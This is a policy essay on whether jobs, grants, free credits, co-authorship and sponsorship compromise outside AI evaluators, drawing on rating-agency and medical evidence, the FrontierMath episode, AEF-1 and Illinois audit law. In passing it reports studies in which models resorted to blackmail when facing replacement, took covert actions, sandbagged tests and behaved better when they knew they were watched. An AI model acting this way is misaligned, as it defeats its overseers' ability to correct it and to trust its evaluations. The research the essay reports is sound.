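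where α is her ability, e is her effort, and ε is luck. The bank can't observe ability or effort separately, so it hires analysts whose measured accuracy exceeds some standard. The agency pays a fixed salary. An analyst therefore works up to the point where

C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU.

The left side is the disutility to her of a little more effort. On the right, p′(e) is how much that effort raises her chance of a job at the bank, and ΔEU is how much better off the job would make her. If another week of checking has a disutility of 4 and raises her chance of a job worth 300 by two percentage points, the expected gain from the job is 6, so she does the checking. If the job were worth only 150, the expected gain would be 3 and she would not. A bank that only wants to hire good staff therefore also makes the agency's analysts work harder.

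An accurate analyst also gives good ratings to good companies, so accuracy isn't quite the same as strictness. In AI testing, though, finding a flaw that everyone else missed is an obvious way to show skill, while finding nothing shows much less. Even a tester who hopes to get a job by keeping quiet about a flaw has to search for one first.

#### How to tell the theories apart

If firms reward skill, the monitors they hire should have been more accurate than colleagues doing the same work, and monitors in general should become more accurate when firms are hiring more. If firms reward leniency, the monitors they hire should have been unusually generous to their future employer before the move, but not to other firms.

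A harsh but accurate report could both help and hurt a tester's job prospects, and the number of possible employers may decide which effect is larger. Suppose the report shows her skill and raises her chance of an offer from every other developer by two percentage points, but annoys the company she tested and lowers her chance there by five. With five other developers, she gains ten points in total and loses five, so she has a reason to be frank. With only two, she gains four and loses five, so the report harms her prospects.

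### What happened to credit rating analysts

Rating agencies provide evidence for both theories. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left for companies they had rated. A high rating alone wouldn't prove anything, because an analyst might prefer to join a healthy company. The study therefore compared how the analysts' ratings moved relative to other agencies' ratings.

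Before they changed jobs, the departing analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers. There was no sign that they did so for the other companies they rated, so it is hard to attribute the result to general generosity. Market measures of the employers' credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative. The leniency theory predicts this pattern.

Kempf's 2019 summary describes data on a wider group of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave to securitised finance products, such as bundles of loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. Afterwards, 27% of the analysts joined a prestigious investment bank that sold products Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose products they had rated personally.

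Kempf measured analysts' accuracy by the corrections Moody's later made to their ratings. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts couldn't protect their own records. She compared analysts who had rated the same type of product at the same time, so that an easy job or a good year wouldn't make anyone look more accurate.

Banks preferred the more accurate analysts. On average, an analyst had about a 7% chance of moving to a prestigious bank in any given period. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than her peers had a chance 5.5 percentage points higher, an increase of 78%. The result held when Kempf measured accuracy by the losses that investors eventually suffered, which Moody's couldn't influence.

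These analysts might have been more talented, in which case the hope of a job had not affected their work. Kempf therefore looked at times when the chance of a job changed for reasons outside the analyst's control, such as a sudden rise in the banks' demand for staff. She also used the departures of people who had joined Moody's in the same year as the analyst but rated different products. Both methods implied that when the likelihood of a move rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. The 2017 version found that the improvement after banks announced an expansion came mainly from analysts who were more likely to change careers, which is hard to explain by a change in the products.

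Yet Kempf also found that an analyst's optimism about a particular bank's products made that bank more likely to hire her, although optimism in general didn't help her get a job. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports that analysts rated their future employers' products less accurately during their last year at Moody's. But even when hiring people who had recently rated them, banks seemed to care more about accuracy than optimism.

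Kempf concluded that the hope of a bank job probably improved ratings on the whole, but she was comparing analysts with their colleagues. Many ratings of these products were badly inflated before the 2008 crisis, and if everyone at an agency is too lenient, the most accurate person there may still be too lenient. Her study therefore can't show that the agency as a whole resisted the banks that paid its fees.

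### Why other studies disagree

Studies of other professions also reach conflicting results, and Kempf persuasively attributes the conflict to what they measure. Those that check whether a monitor had dealt with the particular employer that later hired her tend to find favours, while those that count moves into an industry as a whole tend to find that good or strict monitors do better.

Patent examiners are an example of the first pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2017 that examiners at the US patent office granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms near those employers. An examiner can't have had offers from all the nearby firms, so this finding suggests that people may do favours for employers who have promised them nothing.

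By contrast, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal found in 2015 that the SEC's harsher lawyers were more likely to get jobs at private law firms. These lawyers had brought cases against companies, but usually not against the law firms that hired them. A firm that defends clients against the SEC has good reason to hire a lawyer who used to win cases against such clients. Other researchers found that lenient bank regulators had worse job prospects in finance.

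Stock analysts look more like the patent examiners. Kempf cites a 2014 study by Lourie, in which analysts became more optimistic about a company before it hired them and more pessimistic about other companies. Research republished by Hedge Fund Alpha found that analysts who biased their forecasts for potential employers later had more successful careers, while bias about other companies brought no such benefit.

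AI testing resembles the less comfortable group. Moody's analysts were almost four times as likely to move soon to a bank whose products they weren't rating as to one whose products they were, so most of them had little to gain by flattering a particular bank. A METR researcher who wants to work on frontier models has few possible employers, and METR has probably tested models from most of them, so the company that hires her is likely to be one she has judged.

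Skill should still count for a lot in hiring, because developers badly need people who can find faults in their models, and they can judge a tester's work better than the public can. A tester who wants a job at OpenAI therefore won't necessarily be easy on it. But she can run the tests skilfully and still soften the wording of her summary. A developer can reward both, and there are too few AI cases to measure which developers value more.

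### What a cooling-off period catches

A cooling-off period stops a tester from joining a developer for some time after she tests its models. It would prevent most job offers during a test, because few companies would make an offer that the candidate couldn't accept for two years. It would also discourage the sort of favour ProMarket describes, which appeared in the analyst's last year before she moved.

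A two-year wait would not end a tester's longer-term hopes of a job at the developer. If she values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, a job worth 100 today is worth 81 after the wait. If there is also only an even chance that the developer will still want her by then, it is worth about 40. The rule would weaken the incentive considerably, but a tester at the start of her career could still be willing to wait.

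The rule could also miss less direct offers of work. The developer might take the tester on as a consultant, arrange a post for her at a company it has invested in, or hire her husband. A good rule would cover all paid work across the developer's corporate group, though it could hardly forbid a whole family to work in AI. A cooling-off period also does nothing about past employment unless it bars people from assessing a developer for some time after they leave it.

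#### The cost in recruits

A long ban on moving to developers could leave evaluators with fewer staff. Suppose a recruit thinks there is a one-in-four chance she will later want to move to a developer for $300,000 a year more. A two-year delay would cost her $600,000 if that happened, or $150,000 on average, and an evaluator would have to offer her about that much to compensate. METR could perhaps afford it, but smaller groups couldn't, and some of the people METR wants might refuse anyway.

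Workers seem to care about restrictions on their later jobs. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao used payroll data on 23 million US federal employees, who face such restrictions only when their base salary passes a threshold. A significant number of employees clustered just below the threshold, apparently because they were willing to forgo some pay to avoid the restrictions.

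The clustering shows that officials value a possible job in industry before they have one, which supports the idea that an unspoken hope of a job can matter. It doesn't show that they treated any company leniently. It is also a reason for regulators to avoid a rule with a sharp threshold, since the people it is meant to cover may arrange to stay outside it. For instance, if an AI rule covered only "lead evaluators", many assessments might be set up without a lead evaluator.

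#### How wide should the ban be?

Kempf argues that banning analysts from joining any firm in the industry would discourage effort more than banning them from joining firms they had recently rated. The narrower ban leaves an ambitious analyst with other employers to impress. In AI, it might not be much narrower in practice. If it applied for two years after each test, a tester who assesses models from all the main developers once a year would have to leave testing and wait before any of them could hire her.

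The regulator could reduce this drawback by applying the ban to individual testers rather than whole organisations. At METR, the team inside Anthropic works separately from the rest, so the regulator could ban its six members from joining Anthropic without banning their colleagues. The six could still apply to OpenAI or Google. Evaluators would have to keep each tester on one developer for a while, and would lose some of the insight that comes from comparing several.

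Under the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The accountant may take the job, but the company then has to find another auditor. This works because there are other auditors. If Anthropic had to stop using METR for a year every time it hired someone from the team, the public could lose more than Anthropic did, and a developer could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its staff.

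#### Checking the work after someone leaves

A regulator could also let testers join developers and then have their work rechecked. Kempf explains that since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American rating agencies have had to disclose when an analyst joins a company she helped to rate, and to review the ratings she worked on. An AI evaluator could do the same whenever a tester joined a developer within, say, a year of testing its models. Someone who hadn't worked on the test would review her transcripts, scoring decisions and changes to the draft.

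If the findings were sound, the report would stand and the tester would keep her new job. If they were too mild, the evaluator could correct them in public, which would cut short the developer's gain and damage the tester's reputation. Honest testers would lose little, so the rule should deter fewer recruits than a ban.

Such a review would, however, come too late to affect a decision to release a model, and reviewers can find only what the records contain. They would probably catch a suppressed transcript or an odd choice of score, but not a search the tester never ran. Evaluators would also have to find a reviewer, and the person best able to judge the tester's work might be hoping for a job at the same company. An evaluator can make that job less tempting by paying its own staff more, but METR already offers up to half a million dollars and has no shares to offer.

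## Do grants, free credits and co-authorship bind outside researchers?

Many people who study AI models work neither for a developer nor for a professional evaluator. A university psychologist who studies how a chatbot responds to distressed teenagers may have no interest in a job at OpenAI, so a cooling-off period wouldn't affect her. But she needs funding, access to the models and published papers, and a developer can help her with all three.

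Developers usually give this support before a study has findings, so it can't be a reward for those findings. A researcher may still hope for another grant, and a developer can influence what the public learns by choosing which studies to support.

### What developers offer

The smallest kind of support is free use of models that anyone can buy. OpenAI offers researchers credits worth up to $1,000, which expire after a year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, its reviewers check that applicants are genuine and that their proposals fit the programme's priorities. Researchers who want more credits must apply again, and can describe their progress.

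Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which Anthropic gives $1,000, or more in rare cases, for work on safety topics it considers high priority. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and reserves the right to reject any of them without explanation.

Researchers don't appear to need permission to publish. OpenAI welcomes research on its models' weaknesses in its *Sharing & publication policy*, which mentions no approval step. But both companies apply their usual rules of use to researchers, so someone who tries to make a model misbehave could lose their account. Developers have suspended people doing good-faith research without warning or a chance to appeal. OpenAI now invites researchers to appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake.

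Cash grants are much larger. OpenAI announced two rounds in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) and *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). Anthropic opened a round for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) reports that round's grant sizes and publication terms.

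| Grant round | Money | Who chooses the projects | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health | Up to $2 million in total | A panel of internal researchers and experts | Projects should produce data, tests or insights that can inform OpenAI's safety work |
| OpenAI, teenagers | $5 million in total, up to $1 million each | A panel of internal experts and advisers | Encouraged but not required |
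| Anthropic, wellbeing | $5 million in total, typically $500,000 to $1.5 million each | Anthropic | Required, as open-source work that Anthropic can't veto or delay |

Fellowships also bring outside researchers into contact with the developer's own researchers. Anthropic planned a first group of 10 to 15 fellows and has since taken more than 200. They work for four months, usually on a project an Anthropic mentor suggested. For groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow. OpenAI began a fellowship in September that provides a stipend, computing and mentors but no access to internal systems (OpenAI, 2026).

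More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full-time. A fellow can reasonably treat the four-month fellowship as a long job interview, and might avoid a project that would embarrass Anthropic. Some fellows have still published unwelcome results. One project put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, and found that models from different developers would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement. A flaw that rivals' models share probably damages a developer less than one found only in its own, so this project is better evidence that fellows can report bad news than that they can report bad news about Anthropic alone.

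### How credits differ from cash

A laboratory usually values $1,000 in credits at less than $1,000 in cash, but the credits also cost the developer less than that.

Suppose the developer gives a laboratory $1,000 of free credits, and running the models costs the developer $300. The laboratory couldn't have afforded the credits and would have preferred new equipment, so it values them at $500. The transfer efficiency, which is the value to the laboratory divided by the cost to the developer, is 500 divided by 300, or about 1.7. If the laboratory would have bought the same service anyway, the credits are worth the full $1,000 to it, but the developer loses a $1,000 sale, so the efficiency is only 1.

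Favours to researchers with little money therefore cost a developer the least. OpenAI says it especially wants to help these researchers, and there are good reasons to do so. But the policy could also give OpenAI the most influence over the researchers who have the fewest alternatives.

The usual award is too small to keep many researchers quiet. A professor with a large grant from a public funder won't hide a dangerous flaw for $1,000. But credits can be a substantial part of the budget for an organisation that runs models all day. METR has received free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but doesn't publish what they are worth.

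If METR used separate accounts for tests and for its other work, a regulator could tell how much of its free use was necessary for testing and how much was a general subsidy, because developers record how many tokens each account uses. The regulator could then restrict the subsidy without stopping the tests, though METR might have to raise more from donors to replace it.

Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees, but this leaves out free credits because its policy defines funding as money. It promises to disclose credits in any research that uses them. A reader of one report can therefore see that Transluce used free credits, but can't work out from the annual figures how much it depends on them.

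Free use is a weak reward if the developer gives it to almost everyone. R&D World reports that OpenAI will offer free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academic researchers. A programme this large also makes it impractical to ban testers from accepting anything from a developer, since the ban could exclude many academics from testing its models. A regulator would do better to focus on scarce benefits that the developer hands out case by case.

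### Choosing the questions

Even if every researcher reports honestly, a developer can shape the evidence by choosing which projects to support. Suppose it receives 100 good proposals, 80 on improving a chatbot's safeguards and 20 on whether the chatbot makes users dependent on it. If it funds only ten, all on safeguards, the result is ten honest papers from which the public learns nothing about dependence.

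OpenAI's criteria for the teenage grants let it decide what would be useful to know, but they don't obviously favour flattering research. OpenAI may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT, and its reviewers consider whether the work complements its own research agenda. They also consider whether the project can produce trustworthy findings, regardless of whether these favour AI companies, and applicants have to disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI also required an interim update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, which gives it early warning of unfavourable results.

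Researchers with free credits may study the model those credits cover and neglect its competitors. A laboratory with $1,000 in OpenAI credits can ask ChatGPT thousands of questions, but would have to pay to ask Claude the same ones. This could even work against OpenAI, since more people would be looking for faults in its product. But readers could then learn a lot about ChatGPT's faults without finding out whether other models share them.

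A funder can also influence the method. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks for tests that count both harmful answers and refusals of reasonable requests as failures. This is scientifically sound, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It may also suit a company that sells its model's answers, since a test that penalises refusals gives it a reason to relax safeguards. The guidance is public, so critics can challenge it more easily than advice a funder gives in a private call.

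Developers can generally choose whom they support and for how long. The fullest published terms cover Anthropic's credits for scientific research, which are separate from its safety programme. Anthropic chooses the recipients at its sole discretion and can cancel the programme at any time. Recipients agree to take part in surveys and interviews, and they let Anthropic use their names and photographs for promotion worldwide, with no time limit. An outsider could easily find out who received these credits, but would find it very hard to show that Anthropic turned someone down for being critical.

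### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024, the nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch kept the problems secret so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder.

On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that four earlier versions of the paper hadn't mentioned OpenAI. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential without knowing who was paying.

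Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

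Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for the launch of o3. The agreement let Epoch tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but Epoch told only some of them and never named the company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted on LessWrong that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

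#### Could outsiders trust the score?

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise wouldn't reassure him much, because he didn't see how anyone could check it. Others noted that OpenAI could benefit without breaking the promise. It could test each new version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score, while its competitors could not.

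Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's 25% score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished an independent test. When Epoch later tested the public version of o3, it measured about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch used a different selection of problems and probably less computing power.

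There is no sign that Epoch altered a result to please OpenAI, its sponsor. OpenAI gained private use of an important test and several weeks in which the public thought the test had no connection with any developer. Epoch got the money for a benchmark it might otherwise have struggled to build. Both had sound reasons to cooperate, but neither the private use nor the money required the public to be ignorant of the deal.

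A regulator could prevent this secrecy quite easily by banning contracts that hide a sponsor's name or its access to the data, since it would only have to read the contract to enforce the ban. Some sponsors might withdraw, but a benchmark whose sponsor insists on anonymity has doubtful value as independent evidence anyway.

#### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Its *Funders* page now lists three projects for OpenAI: the original benchmark, a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data, and software to check solutions to a related set of unsolved problems. It also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

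Readers can now see that OpenAI returned as a customer, which they couldn't have known in November 2024. They can't see how much OpenAI pays, because Epoch publishes amounts for its larger donations but not for these contracts. Epoch may also leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. It says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a project, and that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its partners.

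### Apollo and OpenAI's joint paper

A developer gives up almost nothing by sharing credit for a paper, and that credit can advance a researcher's career. Shared credit can also accurately reflect work that neither side could have done alone. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Apollo and OpenAI, is a good example.

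The paper is about "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer doesn't share. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. Apollo helped test whether the training worked. The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

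Across 26 kinds of test, the training reduced the rate of covert actions in o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this made them behave better. They state plainly in the paper that this could explain part of the improvement. Co-authorship with OpenAI evidently didn't stop Apollo from publishing the most important reason to doubt the result.

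Apollo gained an experiment it couldn't have run alone, since only OpenAI could retrain o3. Apollo could also study the model's reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from users. OpenAI gained help with a difficult problem and more credible results than it could have produced alone. In its answers to an OECD reporting scheme, OpenAI describes tests by METR and Apollo as "an additional layer of validation".

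#### Seeing the names but not the reason

A regulator can observe co-authorship without any investigation, because the authors' names are at the top of the paper. The reason for the partnership is much harder to establish, since the author list would look the same whether OpenAI chose its partner for skill, reputation or past discretion. In Apollo's case, an earlier favour seems an unlikely explanation, because Apollo had reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o1 model was capable of scheming.

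A flat ban on joint papers would be easy to enforce, but it would have prevented this experiment. The partnership does create a problem now that Apollo is to look for scheming in OpenAI's models as an embedded evaluator. If OpenAI used the same training on those models, Apollo would be judging a method it has publicly helped to develop. Its researchers might find it harder to conclude that the method had failed, even if they didn't care what OpenAI thought. A regulator could let Apollo collect the evidence but have someone who hadn't worked on the paper decide what it shows about the training.

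Working with a developer's staff can also have practical advantages. Joining Anthropic's credit programme doesn't exempt researchers from its rules against misuse, even if they are trying to break its safeguards for research. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process for an exemption. Others can apply to a programme that pays for reports of weaknesses in the safeguards. This is sensible because Anthropic has to know whom it is trusting, but it means a good relationship with the staff can affect who gets to attack the model without losing their account. Anthropic could reduce this advantage by letting qualified researchers without staff contacts apply for the exemption directly.

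### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has enough data to measure whether support from AI developers changes researchers' findings. Bak-Coleman compares evaluators' ties to the AI industry with researchers' ties to drug companies, on which there is a lot of data. The main source is *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that combines the results of medical studies.

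A review covered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to find that the treatment worked, so if 50 in every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions matched their own results less often, which suggests that some of the bias came from how the results were written up.

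The evidence on harmful side effects was inconclusive. Only four papers contributed to that comparison, and their results were compatible with sponsored studies being either much less likely to be favourable or almost three times as likely.

#### What causes the gap?

Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the standard checks of scientific quality. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks couldn't explain.

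Part of the gap could come from the choice of treatments to test rather than from bias. A company with ten possible drugs will pay for large trials of the two that look most promising, and those trials should succeed more often. Independent researchers may prefer to test treatments that people have begun to doubt.

That can't explain the results when companies compared their drugs with each other's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the reported outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the sponsored comparisons. The drugs can't all be better than one another. The researchers pointed to choices, such as the dose of the competing drug, that can bias a trial without anyone falsifying data.

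Failed trials can also go unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator against what journals later published. The regulator considered 38 positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 weren't published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published as failed or doubtful.

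Experts still disagree about what to do with this evidence. In 2013, Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, argued that anyone assessing a medical study should treat its funding as a possible source of bias in its own right. The statistician Jonathan Sterne disagreed and preferred to look for the specific faults through which funding might cause bias. His approach is fairer to an honest sponsored study, but it only works for faults the assessor can see, such as a badly chosen dose in a published trial, and can't be applied to trials that were never published.

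#### How far the comparison goes

A drug company that sponsors a trial often helps to design it and analyse the data. A developer that gives a student $1,000 in credits does neither, so the 27% figure is weak evidence about such small awards. The medical evidence is more relevant when the developer chooses the question, supplies the model, suggests the method and sees early results.

Even small benefits may do harm, though. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug's maker, at an average cost of less than $20, prescribed that drug more often than doctors who had accepted none. Doctors who already liked a drug might have been more willing to accept a meal from its maker, so the study doesn't show that the meals changed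 what they prescribed.

The most useful lesson for AI is that sponsors can influence the evidence without anyone lying. A regulator could ask researchers who receive a developer's money to register their plans in advance and publish whatever they find. Anthropic already requires publication for its wellbeing grants, while OpenAI only encourages it for its grants on teenagers. If researchers with an OpenAI grant got results unfavorable to ChatGPT and moved on without publishing, OpenAI would have their final report, but the public might never see the results.

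### Research that wouldn't otherwise exist

The best argument for this support is that many of the studies wouldn't happen without it, and an imperfectly independent study of teenagers and chatbots may well be better than none. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and that outside teams are needed to test different assumptions and explore ideas that don't fit any developer's plans.

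The number of applicants supports this argument. OpenAI received more than 1,000 entries for its $2 million mental health round. Divided equally, the money would have come to less than $2,000 each, so most applicants must have received nothing. Some of them presumably found money elsewhere, but a field with plenty of other funders wouldn't produce so many applications. Banning developers' grants now would leave more researchers without funding.

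As with fees for testing, though, developers could pay without choosing who gets the money. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by UK AISI, and says it has no influence over the selection. The fund has more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and UK AISI lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the other backers. A researcher who criticises OpenAI has much less to fear from a fund like this than from OpenAI's own panel.

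The fund isn't entirely free of the problem, because UK AISI also tests OpenAI's models. The money goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay the testers' salaries, but it makes the institute's programme larger and more prominent. A developer could threaten not to contribute to the next round. Because several governments and charities also contribute, the institute could probably carry on without any one company. A regulator could weaken the threat further by requiring developers to commit their contributions for several years.

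Independent administration can also end. The AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from developers and charities, began in 2023 under an outside manager, the Meridian Institute. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Since then the developers' own industry group has managed the fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

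## What do present laws and standards disclose or forbid?

By December 2026, evaluators had written their own rules on conflicts of interest, and Illinois and California had passed laws on AI audits. These rules and laws deal mostly with fees, shareholdings and other business, which leave records. They do much less about the next engagement, future access and later jobs. The evaluators' rules are voluntary, and no state law will require a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor before 2028.

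### The evaluators' own standard

Transluce founded and still chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 research organisations. The Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators apply the standard to themselves by filling in a checklist.

Bak-Coleman quotes the parts of AEF-1 that matter most for side benefits:

- The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator."
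- The evaluator must have disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time.

A breach of the rule on control would usually leave evidence, such as a board seat or a clause in a shareholders' agreement. Only someone who already knows about a conflict can tell that its disclosure is missing. No authority checks the answers, so readers and critics have to.

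#### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented family. A man gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who works there, and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the developer, and his charity funds the organisation. While the man is testing the developer's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

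AEF-1's specific questions are probably too narrow. The one on employment covers only people who work for both the developer and the evaluator at the same time, so it misses a job that ended last month or an offer that is still open. But AEF-1 also imposes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. A job offer from the developer is plainly relevant, so an evaluator who kept quiet about one would break the standard. METR disclosed job talks with Anthropic, although the employment question did not require it. Loosely written questions can therefore be enough when an evaluator is candid, but an evaluator with something to hide can answer each one accurately and still leave out a relevant conflict.

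Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better questions could fix the problem with relatives. Donors' stakes are harder to disclose because an evaluator may not know what its donors own, though it could ask the largest ones.

Adding another question would not resolve his objection about future access. An evaluator can't disclose an invitation it hasn't received, and every evaluator that hopes to test the next model would have to give the same answer.

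AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. The extra length isn't much of a fault, since AEF-1 also covers practical matters such as how long a test needs. Bak-Coleman complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI and that it ignores the research on conflicts of interest in other fields. This is a stronger criticism, because medical journals already ask about recent jobs and AEF-1 does not.

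In November 2026, Bak-Coleman questioned the independence of the Forum's members, which share donors and people. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser at Transluce. In response, some people involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed him to AEF-1. The standard can help with questions about conflicts in a single evaluation, but it can't remove his main worry that a small circle of connected organisations writes the rules for its own work.

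### The open letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its public letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. They acknowledge that AEF-1 is only an example of what evaluators need and that "far more work will be necessary".

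The letter says frontier developers shouldn't own or govern the organisations that embed evaluators. It also rules out other significant business with developers and rewards that depend on findings.

The ban on rewards is the broadest in any of these texts because it covers "any form of payment or other reward". The letter therefore forbids a developer to offer a job, a second invitation or early access to the next model in return for a mild report. Company records would show ownership or a sales partnership, but rarely a condition attached to an invitation. The word "significant" will also cause arguments, because a $50,000 contract might be significant to a small nonprofit but would be negligible to Accenture.

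The letter also indirectly addresses the prospect of another engagement. Its signatories want funding arrangements that make evaluators confident they will keep their funding after an unflattering report, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. They also want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, which would leave the developer less access to grant as a favour.

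None of this binds anyone, and the signatories have no power to stop an arrangement like Anthropic's with Accenture.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year.

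These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", their own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied. The Act restricts the deal between them in two ways:

- The developer may not hire an auditor if either of them has a "financial interest in the other party".
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

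The Act requires an "independent audit" but doesn't define independence or financial interest. A shareholding must count as a financial interest, and the ordinary audit fee can't, because the Act allows it. Much of what developers give evaluators is neither of these, so a court would have to decide whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic counts, and whether a large gift of computing credits does.

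The ban also mentions only the developer and the third party. The Act defines "affiliate" but doesn't use it in the ban, so a developer could argue that business with the auditor's parent company is allowed.

Shares owned by the auditor's staff raise a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors will come from AI companies and may be unable to sell their shares for a period. The ban doesn't expressly cover shares held by staff. The auditor would have to disclose these assessors' conflicts in its report, but could apparently still let them do the work.

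#### What the public will see

The audit report must name the people who worked on it, describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and list any conflicts these people have. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer would struggle to justify redacting a job offer to an auditor on any of these grounds.

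The developer doesn't have to publish the fee, its other dealings with the auditor, or the names of firms it considered and rejected. It can also replace the auditor every year without giving a reason. The Act has no rule on auditors taking jobs with the developer after the audit.

From January 2027, Illinois will also require a privately held developer to tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, and who did in the previous five years. The state could compare these names with evaluators' donors. But a founder with 2% wouldn't appear, and the threshold for companies listed on a stock market is 50%, so Anthropic's list could well be empty if it goes public.

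#### Who enforces it, and with what evidence

Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer pays the fines, and the Act has no penalty for the auditor. The Act doesn't list hiring an auditor with a financial interest as a separate offence, so the Attorney General would presumably argue that the developer had failed to obtain an independent audit.

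In an earlier example, an adverse finding reduced a developer's value by $100 million. A $1 million fine is 1% of that, so a developer with that much at stake could regard it as a modest cost even if the Attorney General caught every forbidden deal.

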